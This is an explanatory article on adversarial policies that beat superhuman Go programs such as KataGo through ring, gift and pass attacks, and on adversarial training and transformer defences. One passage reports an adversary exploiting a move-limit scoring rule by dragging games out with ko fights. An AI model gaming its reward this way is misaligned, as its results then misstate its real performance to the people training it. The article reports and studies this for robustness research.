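The team compared the network's activations, or internal numbers, layer by layer to see where the evaluations diverge. The network they studied has more than 40 layers, each with 256 channels. Each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board.

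In layer 25, the activations for the two positions in a pair were fairly similar. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board, most clearly two that the team labelled M4 and K15. The table shows how these two channels responded to each change:

| Position | Change | State of the ring | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two neighbouring stones swap colours | Dead | Strong |
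| From a team member's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead | Strong |
| Based on one of the adversary's games | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Visible but fainter |
| Based on the same adversary game | The latest move changes, with the ring already broken | Broken in both versions | Nothing unusual |

The last row is a check that the channels don't react to just any small change. Wang and colleagues suggest the signal is fainter in the row above because the ring there is safe. Another possible reason is that Black could still complete the broken ring in that pair, so the network may have treated both versions as rings to some extent.

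The team then gave the same ring position to the original victim network and a later version trained on ring positions. The same channels in layer 26 differed again, so training on rings had changed them in much the same way as removing the ring from the board.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause of the mistake, though they seem to be the most affected part of the network. The team compared nine versions of the network from successive stages of training, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. The versions differed little up to about layer 11. The most recent version then began to diverge from the others, clearly by about layer 16 and especially from about layer 21.

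Another reason for caution is that M4 and K15 may reflect the wrong evaluation without causing it. The network gives the two positions in a pair very different chances of winning, so a channel that simply records who is ahead would also differ between them, and could do so across the whole board, as these channels do. The sign of the difference also depended on whose turn it was, which fits this explanation. One way to test this would be to change the channels' values while the network evaluates a ring and see whether its prediction changes. The team suggested these channels as a place for targeted interventions but reported only comparisons.

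### How a loop could defeat counting

Wu suggests that KataGo makes this mistake because its network at the time was convolutional, so each layer updated a point using only the points next to it. Information could cross the board only from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. To judge whether a large group is safe, the network has to combine information from stones that may be more than a dozen points apart.

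A simple way to count a group's liberties would be for each stone to pass on a running total. For example, a stone with one liberty of its own that receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour would pass four to its western neighbour. The totals are right if the group branches like a tree, because every path ends. If the group forms a loop, however, the totals can travel around it and the same liberties get counted again.

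A small model, which is an illustration and not something that anyone has found inside KataGo, shows how this would happen. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and assume that no liberty touches two stones. At each step, stone $i$ sends its neighbour $j$ the message

$$m_{i\to j}^{(t+1)} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}^{(t)},$$

where the sum covers the other stones connected to $i$ and all messages start at zero. After $t$ steps, the stone's estimate of the group's liberties is

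$$c_i^{(t)} = \ell_i + \sum_k m_{k\to i}^{(t)},$$

where the sum now covers all its neighbours.

Take a ring of 12 black stones around a square block of four white ones, and suppose that each black stone has exactly one liberty, outside the ring. The correct total is 12. For comparison, lay another 12 black stones in a straight line, again with one liberty each. The rule gives these estimates:

| Steps | Stone at the end of the line | Any stone in the ring |
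|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 11 | 12 | 23 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 |

In the line, the estimate reaches 12 and stays there. In the ring, each stone receives messages from both sides, and each message grows by one at every step, so the estimate after $t$ steps is $1+2t$. It passes the correct total at the sixth step and keeps growing. A player relying on it would think the ring was getting safer, although nothing on the board had changed.

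A real network has a fixed number of layers, each of which can learn a different rule, and it doesn't have to add numbers exactly. But any method of this kind needs some way to recognize liberties it has already counted. Wu compares the mistake to a common programming error, in which a procedure that explores a set of connected points doesn't record which ones it has visited. Leaving out the record makes the procedure shorter and saves memory, and it still works on trees, but it fails on loops.

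Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should not cause this problem. A few layers can recognize the whole shape, and such eyes appear in almost every game.

A simple miscount of liberties can't easily explain why KataGo often stays confident until one move before its ring is captured. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the program, KataGo's network receives separate markers for stones with one, two and three liberties, so it has to work out only larger numbers for itself. One move before the capture, the ring would normally be down to its last few liberties, and the input would show this.

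Counting eyes twice would explain the misjudgment better than counting liberties twice. Two eyes make a group safe, so a network that counted one eye twice could judge the group safe even when it was short of liberties. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, described the faulty method as counting eyes, liberties or both. He has since said that his tests show the same misjudgment with eyes, and he has advised researchers to study eyes first because they are easier to analyse. He also expects the network to track something less exact than liberties, such as how many moves an opponent would realistically need to capture the group.

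Wu says he is more than 70% confident that his explanation is broadly right, even if some details are wrong. The paired positions show that rings cause the misjudgment, but nobody has found the counting procedure in KataGo's network.

### Why self-play didn't teach KataGo about rings

A convolutional network could in principle learn a method that handles loops, but Wu argues that self-play gave KataGo too little incentive to learn one. He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators.

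Even when a large ring appears, the faulty method may give the right answer by luck. A ring can live with eyes that would normally be false. A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it aren't all connected, so the opponent can eventually capture some of them. In a ring, those stones may be connected through the rest of the ring, which makes the eye real. Players call such a group a two-headed dragon. A network that overestimates the safety of rings will often be right about these groups, so training won't correct its method.

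According to Wu, researchers had noticed before the attack that AlphaZero-style programs often misjudged two-headed dragons. The adversary was the first program to aim for such positions.

Rings vary widely, so their rarity is only part of the explanation. If 0.1% of KataGo's 57 million training games contained large rings, that would still be 57,000 games, which might be enough if all rings posed the same problem. But a ring may be large or small, and it may have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be in a race with that group, with stones outside, or with both. Wu points out that the number of combinations grows so quickly that self-play can't cover them all.

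Ordinary races to capture can also be difficult, even for professionals, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn them reasonably well. Too little of what it learns carries over to rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that learning about one kind of ring doesn't transfer smoothly to other kinds either. The systems they attacked learned to resist particular ring attacks but had trouble with variants that looked only subtly different to human players.

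The rarity explanation also has some direct support. After Wu set a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games to start from ring positions, the network's predictions for many of these positions changed dramatically within two months. He takes this as a sign that such positions had previously been much rarer than that. It also shows that the network could learn at least some of these cases once it had trained on enough of them.

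### Why search doesn't correct the mistake

Search can catch errors like this by playing out the moves that follow, but it may need many visits even when the trap is short. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which the adversary could capture the ring three moves after KataGo's last chance to win. With 5,000 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all six. It found a winning move in two positions with 50,000 visits, in four with 250,000 and in five with 500,000. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million.

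Those are very large searches for such short sequences. With 150 legal moves per turn, there would be about 3.4 million sequences of three moves and about $2.6\times10^{17}$ sequences of eight. The network normally narrows the search to promising moves, but here it steers the search away from the danger. If the ring seems permanently safe, a move that defends it looks like a wasted turn. The opponent's attacking moves also look pointless, and KataGo uses the same network to predict the opponent's replies.

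Even when the search finds the danger in one line of play, it may have to find it again in others. Wu has described the same problem in ladders, the long chases that run across the board. A person works out a ladder once and reconsiders it only when something relevant changes, but KataGo's search has to solve it again in every variation because the network's judgment doesn't change during the search.

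In a later online discussion, a commenter suggested that some of the newer attacks might exploit a horizon effect, in which a program misses a loss because it lies beyond the point where the program's calculations stop. On this view, the adversary delays the loss for enough moves that the network does not detect it. The network then gives the important moves such low values that the search hardly ever reaches them.

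Wu replied that most of these attacks were still ring attacks, and that the underlying problem was that the network failed to generalize from ordinary fights to fights involving rings. He said the one exception, an attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones, did not involve a horizon effect either. It depended on a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so search corrected it more easily.

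The commenter's idea is partly right, since adversaries trained against deeper searches do set longer traps. But the length of the trap alone can't explain the network's original mistake. In the paired positions, removing the ring greatly changed the network's evaluation, even though the best moves and the fate of every group stayed the same. The ring causes the network's error, which is harder for the search to correct when the trap is long.

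### Attempts to find the mechanism

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero, identified a very small set of components that are causally responsible for how the network judges ladders, another difficult pattern. This is stronger evidence than the comparisons of KataGo's activations, because it links particular components to the network's decision.

Haoxing Du, who worked on Leela Zero's network, thought it probably wouldn't be hard to get a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works. She hadn't studied the attack herself, and she said that a group working on a related problem about counting liberties had not got very far. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) studied KataGo more generally and broke the value network's output into contributions from combinations of stones. It found that relatively few combinations mattered, though many of them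 involved a large number of stones. The positions came from KataGo's games against itself, which rarely contain the rings that the adversary creates.

Research from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested how well different networks handle rings without tracing the faulty calculation. Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one that also contained transformer blocks, which let distant points exchange information directly, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). On 24 of the adversary's games, the added blocks reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. This fits Wu's view that passing information between neighbours contributes to the problem. But it can't be the only cause, because a network Tseng and colleagues built without a convolutional backbone also lost to ring attacks.

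Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness. Ju and colleagues' two networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of them in the training data would explain the weakness in networks trained either way.

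KataGo's network has also changed since Wang and colleagues examined it. According to KataGo's training website, the main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. The differences in layer 26 come from an older convolutional network, so they may not show how the current one evaluates a ring.

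## Does training against the attacks remove the weakness?

A victim that loses to an unfamiliar kind of opponent could train against that opponent until it stops losing. This defense is called adversarial training, and makers of image classifiers already use it. Researchers have tried it on the robots and, much more extensively, on KataGo. The victims quickly learned to beat the adversaries they trained against, but new adversaries could still beat the retrained victims.

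### Retraining the robot runner

Gleave and colleagues tried this defense on the runner in You Shall Not Pass. They froze the adversary and trained the runner against it, using the same algorithm that had trained the adversary. One copy of the runner played only against the adversary, while another played against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game.

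The adversary won 87% of its games against the original runner but only about 10% against either retrained copy. However, the copy that trained only against the adversary forgot how to get past a normal blocker. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train only on new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The copy with mixed training kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%.

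Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may rely on features of its opponent that are useful in normal games but easy for an adversary to manipulate. Blinding the runner to its opponent similarly let it beat the adversary but made it lose more often to a normal blocker.

The team then trained new adversaries against the two copies. These adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it.

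Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging because the retrained runners seemed to resist being confused, so the attacker had to interfere physically instead. Tripping a runner is also closer to a blocker's job. A runner that can't avoid a body on the ground still has a serious weakness, but a more ordinary one. The experiment covered only one round of retraining in one game, so it can't show whether further rounds would eventually stop adversaries from finding new attacks.

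### KataGo trains on rings

To teach KataGo about rare positions, David Wu was already starting about 14% of its self-play games from specially chosen positions, including some from the difficult Flying Dagger opening. In mid-December 2022, he added positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. KataGo played both sides from these positions and learned from the results as usual.

Wu chose the positions by hand from the adversary's games. He spent several hours adding contrasting versions in which the same group had a different number of liberties or eyes. A network that learned to rate every ring as in danger would get many of these wrong. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from ring positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged.

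The original adversary soon began losing to KataGo. It had won all 50 games against the last large network from before adversarial training, with that network using 200 visits. By May 2023, KataGo's network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the Go project's website. With 1,600 visits, KataGo won all 400 games.

But the attackers also trained the old adversary for another 168 million steps against the newer networks, and it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won seven of 40 games (17.5%), a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still captured rings, but now built them near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. It had also become more specialized, as its win rate against the 2022 network, previously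 97% at 4,096 visits, fell to 56%.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had trained on ring positions for much longer. The table shows the results for each of the three networks against the ring adversary that trained against it. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo network | Extra training for the adversary, in GPU-days | Adversary wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary wins with more search |
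|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The paper's introduction also gives a 92% win rate for a retrained ring adversary, but not how much search the victim used. The table's figures are a better guide to how KataGo performs at full strength.

These results don't suggest that KataGo was steadily becoming harder to attack. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much adversarial training data as the May 2023 one. Yet the attackers beat the 2024 network more often, after about a quarter as much extra training as they were given against the 2023 one.

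The comparison isn't entirely fair, because both later adversaries started from an adversary that had already adapted to the May 2023 network. The attackers had also learned to make their training games more like their test games, and the later KataGo networks had a different design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attack on the December 2023 network was slow partly because its adversary happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. Against that network at 65,536 visits, the adversary trained on the May 2024 network won 35% of games, while the one trained on the December 2023 network itself won 27%.

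Between these two attacks, in February 2024, Wu added positions from the newest adversaries to KataGo's training. By May 2024, this had cut the win rate of the ring adversary that beat the December 2023 network from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had a year earlier. The next adversary then won by building a bigger, more elongated ring.

The training seems to have restricted what an attacker could do. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network put nearly the same arrangement of stones inside every ring, whereas the original attack used more varied arrangements. Tseng and colleagues think the newer adversary varied less because fewer arrangements still worked.

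Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also found this attack difficult to copy. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes his win. He set up a move that threatened to cut off a valuable part of KataGo's group while also filling one of the ring's liberties. He suspects that the obvious threat to cut helped hide the danger to the ring.

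The bigger ring was much easier for him, and he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. So after a year of training on ring positions, KataGo could still lose to a person using a ring attack without computer help.

### The gift attack

The December 2023 network also lost to an attack that didn't involve rings. To encourage a different strategy, Tseng and colleagues trained this adversary from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet settled on rings. It won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, and the team estimates that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary, including the early version, took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

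The attack depends on positional superko, the rule in these games that forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Most rule sets include some form of superko because the ordinary ko rule covers only immediate recaptures, and longer sequences can also return the board to an earlier position.

A simplified example needs only three neighbouring points in a row, $a$, $b$ and $c$. KataGo has a stone on $b$, and the other two points are empty. Point $a$ is inside a group of the adversary's stones that has one eye elsewhere and will die unless it gets another. Point $c$ is next to KataGo's main group, so KataGo could play there to connect its stone safely. Instead, the game continues as follows:

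1. KataGo plays on $a$. Its two stones on $a$ and $b$ now have only one liberty, at $c$.
2. The adversary plays on $c$ and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to play on $b$ and capture the stone on $c$. That would leave a KataGo stone on $b$ and nothing on $a$ or $c$, exactly as before the first move, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary plays on $b$, which turns $a$ into its second eye and saves the whole group.

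Go players call this pattern "sending two, receiving one". KataGo gives up two stones, but the superko rule prevents it from capturing one in return. Even without that rule, KataGo would gain nothing from the exchange, because recapturing would only restore the original position.

In the first sample game in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and repeats the offer several times. At move 263, the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, so the next offer there will let it save its group. KataGo offers the stones again at move 344, and the adversary captures them and completes its second eye at move 347. KataGo still appears to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

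The mistake is surprising because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks moves that those rules currently forbid. But when KataGo offers the stones, the recapture is still legal, so the network has to predict that it will become illegal two moves later.

Wu found that the network's evaluations barely changed when he switched to a different superko rule, so the network seemed not to account for the rule in these positions, where it mattered. He points out that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The same shape appears fairly often in normal games, but usually after a different order of moves, which makes recapturing legal and the shape harmless. His best guess is that the network overgeneralizes from these cases.

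This is similar to Wu's explanation for rings, where a method that nearly always works in self-play fails in a rare case that an adversary can create on purpose. He also found that older KataGo networks misjudged the gift positions, so training on rings probably didn't cause the weakness.

The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits, because the loss is only two or three moves away. Pelrine copied the attack when KataGo played without search, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. He could still set up the right shapes, but KataGo no longer gave him the stones.

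Tseng and colleagues suggest that the rest of the board has to be finely balanced for the attack to work against a searching victim. If KataGo's search finds valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will play them instead of offering the gift. If it finds none, it will predict that the opponent will accept the gift and will detect the danger. The adversary also has to avoid leaving KataGo any strong threats, because forcing a reply elsewhere would change the board and make the recapture legal.

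The adversary found another loophole during its own training. Games that reached a move limit were decided by the current score, and the adversary learned to prolong them with ko fights. About 59% of games were reaching the limit when the team began counting such games as losses for the adversary. This change reduced the share to 22%, and a harsher penalty then reduced it to zero. Without these changes, the adversary might have learned to reach positions that looked like wins only because the game stopped early.

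Wu's additions in February 2024 included gift positions, and they stopped this particular attack. The same adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers had to balance robustness with normal playing strength, and they added new training positions only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more systematic effort would work better. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, then alternated between training the victim and training the adversary for nine rounds.

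In each round, the victim first trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, which stayed frozen. It played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. The games against the adversary supplied only about 10% of the training data, because the victim trained on both sides' moves in self-play but only on its own moves against the adversary. The team then froze the victim and trained the adversary until it won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its compute budget.

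In this method, the victim plays whole games against an opponent that is trying to carry out the attack. This is less efficient than using hand-picked positions, as KataGo's main training run did, because many moves in each game have little to do with the ring, but it needs no Go expertise.

At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained against. Victims rarely reached 100%, and all of them remained vulnerable at four visits. In the first round, the victim stopped improving after less than a quarter of its training. The team kept training it in the hope that it would stop losing, but it didn't.

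The adversaries kept finding variations, but with at least 16 visits, each victim could usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from every previous round. In 2023, a reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted that the victim might learn to avoid rings in one corner, then forget that lesson while learning to handle an adversary that had moved to another corner.

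All nine new adversaries attacked rings, but they built the rings differently. The first put a small living group inside the ring, and the second used a very large group. The fourth, fifth and sixth let the victim invade their territory and surround part of it. The seventh and eighth included kos in the inner group, and the ninth used a compact diamond of four stones. Unlike the network, a person who could defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against them all.

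The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had trained only against victims with up to 512 visits, so its attack still worked against much deeper search. The paper's introduction gives a win rate of 90% without stating the number of visits.

Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training the victim. The adversary's total includes the original cyclic adversary and all nine rounds of attack. The victim's total includes KataGo's original training and every adversary it trained against. The ninth round of attack alone took about 1,000 GPU-days, or less than 4% of the victim's total.

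The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against their own victims at 16 or more visits. If the team had stopped after one of those rounds, the defense would have looked much stronger than it was. Those adversaries had probably missed attacks that were available, because the ninth adversary beat all the earlier victims even at 4,096 visits.

The ninth adversary had developed through every round, an advantage an outsider might not have. The team therefore trained two more adversaries against the final victim, without access to the victims from earlier rounds. The first started from the same early, ring-free version that had led to the gift attack. It still returned to attacking rings, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Its total training took 5% as much compute as the victim's.

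The team named this adversary after atari, the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari and gets the victim to build a ring with bamboo joints. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one point, the owner can connect through the other, so the shape is normally very secure. But every such connection fills one of the group's own liberties.

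In a sample game on the website's *Iterated adversarial training* page, the adversary surrounds the ring and begins threatening to split the joints at move 217. The victim connects at moves 218 and 220, each time reducing the ring's liberties. The victim makes another mistake at move 222, and the adversary then captures the entire ring. The victim could have saved itself by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

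The other new adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and learned to pass on its first few turns. It won about 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When it played Black, its strategy depended on a default KataGo setting that stopped the victim from passing in reply. Without that setting, the victim could have ended the game immediately by passing and won, because White gets a bonus for moving second. Tseng and colleagues think that changing the setting during training would have led to another ring attack. They aren't sure what the passes achieve, apart from giving the victim an unusual opening.

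The two adversaries did badly at high visits, but this doesn't show that the victim was safe there, since the ninth adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. The search for an attack can also be unpredictable. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari adversary had stopped improving at 4,096 visits when its training ended, and its results don't show whether it would have made a similar jump with more training.

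The extra training also slightly reduced the final victim's general strength. At 4,096 visits, its estimated rating was 107 points below that of the original KataGo network, which won 66% of the games between them. The final victim was still far stronger than any human in normal play.

### What would make a Go program robust?

A program can be robust without playing perfectly, and it can resist attacks in one way but not another. Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed three measures of robustness.

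Human robustness means that an opponent can't lead the program into a losing mistake that a person would avoid. The definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can ask a person of ordinary skill to take over some of the program's moves. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer could not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result this way.

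The observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't need to know in advance where the program is weak. The person's good moves must also be intentional. A beginner might capture a stone for no good reason and happen to save a large group, but would stop making such captures after learning more about the game.

All the retrained Go programs fail this test. An amateur could defend against most of the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. A person could defend against the gift attack by connecting the stone instead of offering a second one.

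Training-compute robustness measures how much compute an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. Let $C(\alpha)$ be the compute needed to train an adversary $\alpha$. For a victim $\pi$ and a chosen level $p$, the measure is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\alpha}\{\,C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ wins at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games against } \pi\,\}.$$

The adversary may not use more compute per move than the victim. Dividing the result by the victim's training compute makes different programs easier to compare.

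Experiments can give only an upper limit on this measure, since someone may always find an attack that needs less compute. At $p=0.5$, the limit can never exceed the victim's training compute, because anyone who repeats that training will get a program that wins half its games against the victim. An attacker who can copy the victim's weights needs no training compute to do this, so the measure is useful only when the attacker doesn't have the weights.

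For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, the limit is 9% of the network's training compute, because an adversary trained with that much won 56% of games. For the final victim of the nine rounds, the limit is 5% at 512 visits and 26% at 4,096. At 65,536 visits, the best adversary won only 42% of games against this victim, too few to set a limit.

Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve when it gets more compute during the game, which for a Go program means more visits. A robust program should be able to correct its mistakes with enough compute.

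As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself limited to 512 visits, and measured how its results improved as it searched more. The programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies. They did much better against the gift and atari adversaries, whose attacks stopped working at moderate search. By this measure, a program can be fairly robust to one attack and still be vulnerable to another.

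### Is attack or defense cheaper?

During the nine rounds, training the adversaries took about 18 times as much compute as training the victims. The figures below are in GPU-days:

| Round | Training the victim | Training the next adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
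| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

The ninth adversary came after the last round of defense, so no victim trained against it. Leaving it out reduces the ratio to about 15.

The difference is largely due to the two sides having different tasks. The victim starts as a very strong Go player and has to learn to counter one strategy, which the frozen adversary uses in every game. The adversary has to discover a strategy that beats an opponent trained to resist its previous one. As it improves, it also plays victims that search more, which makes games take longer to generate.

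The exact ratio depends partly on the team's training choices. They stopped training the victims when the victims' results levelled off, but had no consistent rule for stopping the adversaries. They estimate that 420 of the GPU-days spent on the fourth adversary were probably unnecessary, because it had trained against an unsuitable series of opponents.

The 18-fold advantage for defense counts only the compute needed to respond to an attack that someone has already found. A developer who uses this method also has to train the attackers, because the victim can't train against an adversary that doesn't exist. An outside attacker needs only one strategy that the developer missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance seems to favour attackers, even though resisting any particular adversary takes little compute.

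*Adversarial policies in Go* nevertheless calls it a "positive signal" that defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy". If the number of substantially different attacks is limited, a developer could collect enough to cover nearly all of them. Tseng and colleagues think this might be possible, but it would require either more efficient ways to find varied attacks or a network that learns more from each one.

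There is some evidence that attacks need more compute after this training. After the first retraining, the attackers needed much more compute for each gain in win rate than against the undefended network, and they thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. The final victim of the nine rounds was also harder to attack when it searched more. Raising its search from 256 to 1,024 visits meant that the atari adversary needed slightly more than four times as much compute, mainly because each training game used more.

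At low visits, however, nine rounds of defense didn't slow the attacker down. After about 500 GPU-days of training, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits. The original cyclic adversary took longer to reach that level against a KataGo network with no special defense. The attack on the May 2024 network also needed relatively little extra training, although it started from an adversary that had already learned to beat a defended network.

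Adversarial training has made KataGo safer against known attacks and somewhat harder to exploit when it searches deeply, but it hasn't removed the weakness. Whether more training would be enough depends on how quickly new attacks become harder to find. In these experiments the difficulty didn't rise consistently, and nine rounds are too few to predict where it would level off.

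## Would a different network or training method remove it?

Retraining changed KataGo's training data but not its network architecture or its use of self-play. Either could be the source of the weakness, because the programs that first lost to ring attacks shared both. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai all use convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style training. FineArt and Golaxy, both commercial programs, are closed-source but probably follow the same design.

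### Convolution and attention

A convolutional layer updates each point using only that point and its immediate neighbours. If $x_i$ stands for the numbers at point $i$, the core of the calculation is

$$y_i = \sum_{d} W_d\, x_{i+d},$$

where $d$ runs over the nine positions in a three-by-three square and the weights $W_d$ are the same everywhere on the board. Information moves at most one line per layer, so it needs 18 layers to cross a full-size board.

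Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention instead. Each position $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are lists of numbers computed from $x_i$. The layer then takes a weighted average over the whole board:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{n})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{n})},$$

where $n$ is the length of each key. The weights depend on what is on the board, and two stones in opposite corners can affect each other in a single layer.

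Distance does cause trouble for small convolutional networks. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of special-purpose networks, a six-block network (about a dozen layers) can't take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak when very large groups are at stake. But the main victim in the Go experiments had more than 40 layers. It also had a mechanism that gathers information from the whole board within one layer, which David Wu told Go Magic was one of his first improvements to the AlphaZero design. This mechanism can help the network judge who is ahead or whether there is a ko in a far corner. It probably helps less with tracing which stones are connected, and Wu suspects that rings interfere with this tracing.

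### A Go program built on a transformer

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the vulnerability by training a Go program without it. They kept KataGo's input features and output layers but replaced the main body of its network with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and applies attention to them. They padded the board to 20 lines by 20 and divided it into 100 squares, each two points by two.

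Earlier transformer-based Go networks had learned from games played by humans or convolutional programs, and might have inherited blind spots from them. This one learned only from games played by transformers. To save computation, the team began with a four-layer network and moved up to eight and then 16 layers, training each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it played its own. The whole process took 563 GPU-days, less than 4% of the compute used to train the main KataGo victim.

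The resulting agent was weaker than KataGo at the same amount of search, but still very strong. Its estimated rating was just below the highest any human had reached at 32,768 visits, and slightly above it at 65,536. It also played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server, mostly against people who received handicap stones, and reached ninth place.

The team also commissioned three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the Go project's website, describes them. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after mishandling the Flying Dagger opening. Wu trains KataGo on positions from that opening, but the transformer had trained without them. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, which the transformer won by four points.

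The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits, close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer at up to 2,048 visits, the adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, at least 32 times as much search as the transformer had used in training.

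The adversary still wins by capturing rings, though it usually fills the board more densely than the original and keeps its inner groups small. In one sample game on the website, it claims the centre at move 17 and finishes its inner group by move 49. The transformer completes a ring around this group at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captures the inner group, which should remove the danger, but the adversary plays back into the space and builds another. By move 283 the transformer can no longer save the ring, and the adversary captures it at move 335.

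Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer, at 65,536 visits. He built a loosely surrounded square group by move 56, then gave the stones outside the ring plenty of liberties, so that the program could escape only by responding to the danger early. From about move 176 he filled the ring's liberties. The program had no way out after move 208 and resigned at move 244.

### What the transformer's losses rule out

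A transformer without a convolutional backbone can also have this weakness. For comparison, the team trained a ten-block convolutional network by the same procedure, and the adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too. The attack therefore doesn't depend on something specific to attention, and the two kinds of network seem to share much the same fault.

The weakness appeared early in training in both networks and showed no sign of shrinking as they improved. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower level of playing strength, so the transformer may be marginally more robust at the same strength. However, one run of each is weak evidence for such a small difference.

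A transformer somewhat deeper than the 16-layer one tested would probably have the same problem. If 16 layers were too few for the analysis a ring requires, the transformer should do much better on small boards, where a ring has less room. But it was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, and it misjudged a ring the team constructed by hand on an 11×11 board, even with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

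The experiment also leaves open whether convolution makes the problem worse. Attention lets a network compare distant stones, but training still has to reward it for doing so. Wu described to Go Magic a shortcut that nearly always works, which is to treat an eye as false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. The shortcut fails for two-headed dragons. It isn't specific to convolution. If rings are rare in training, a transformer gains little from learning a more complicated rule, even though it could learn one.

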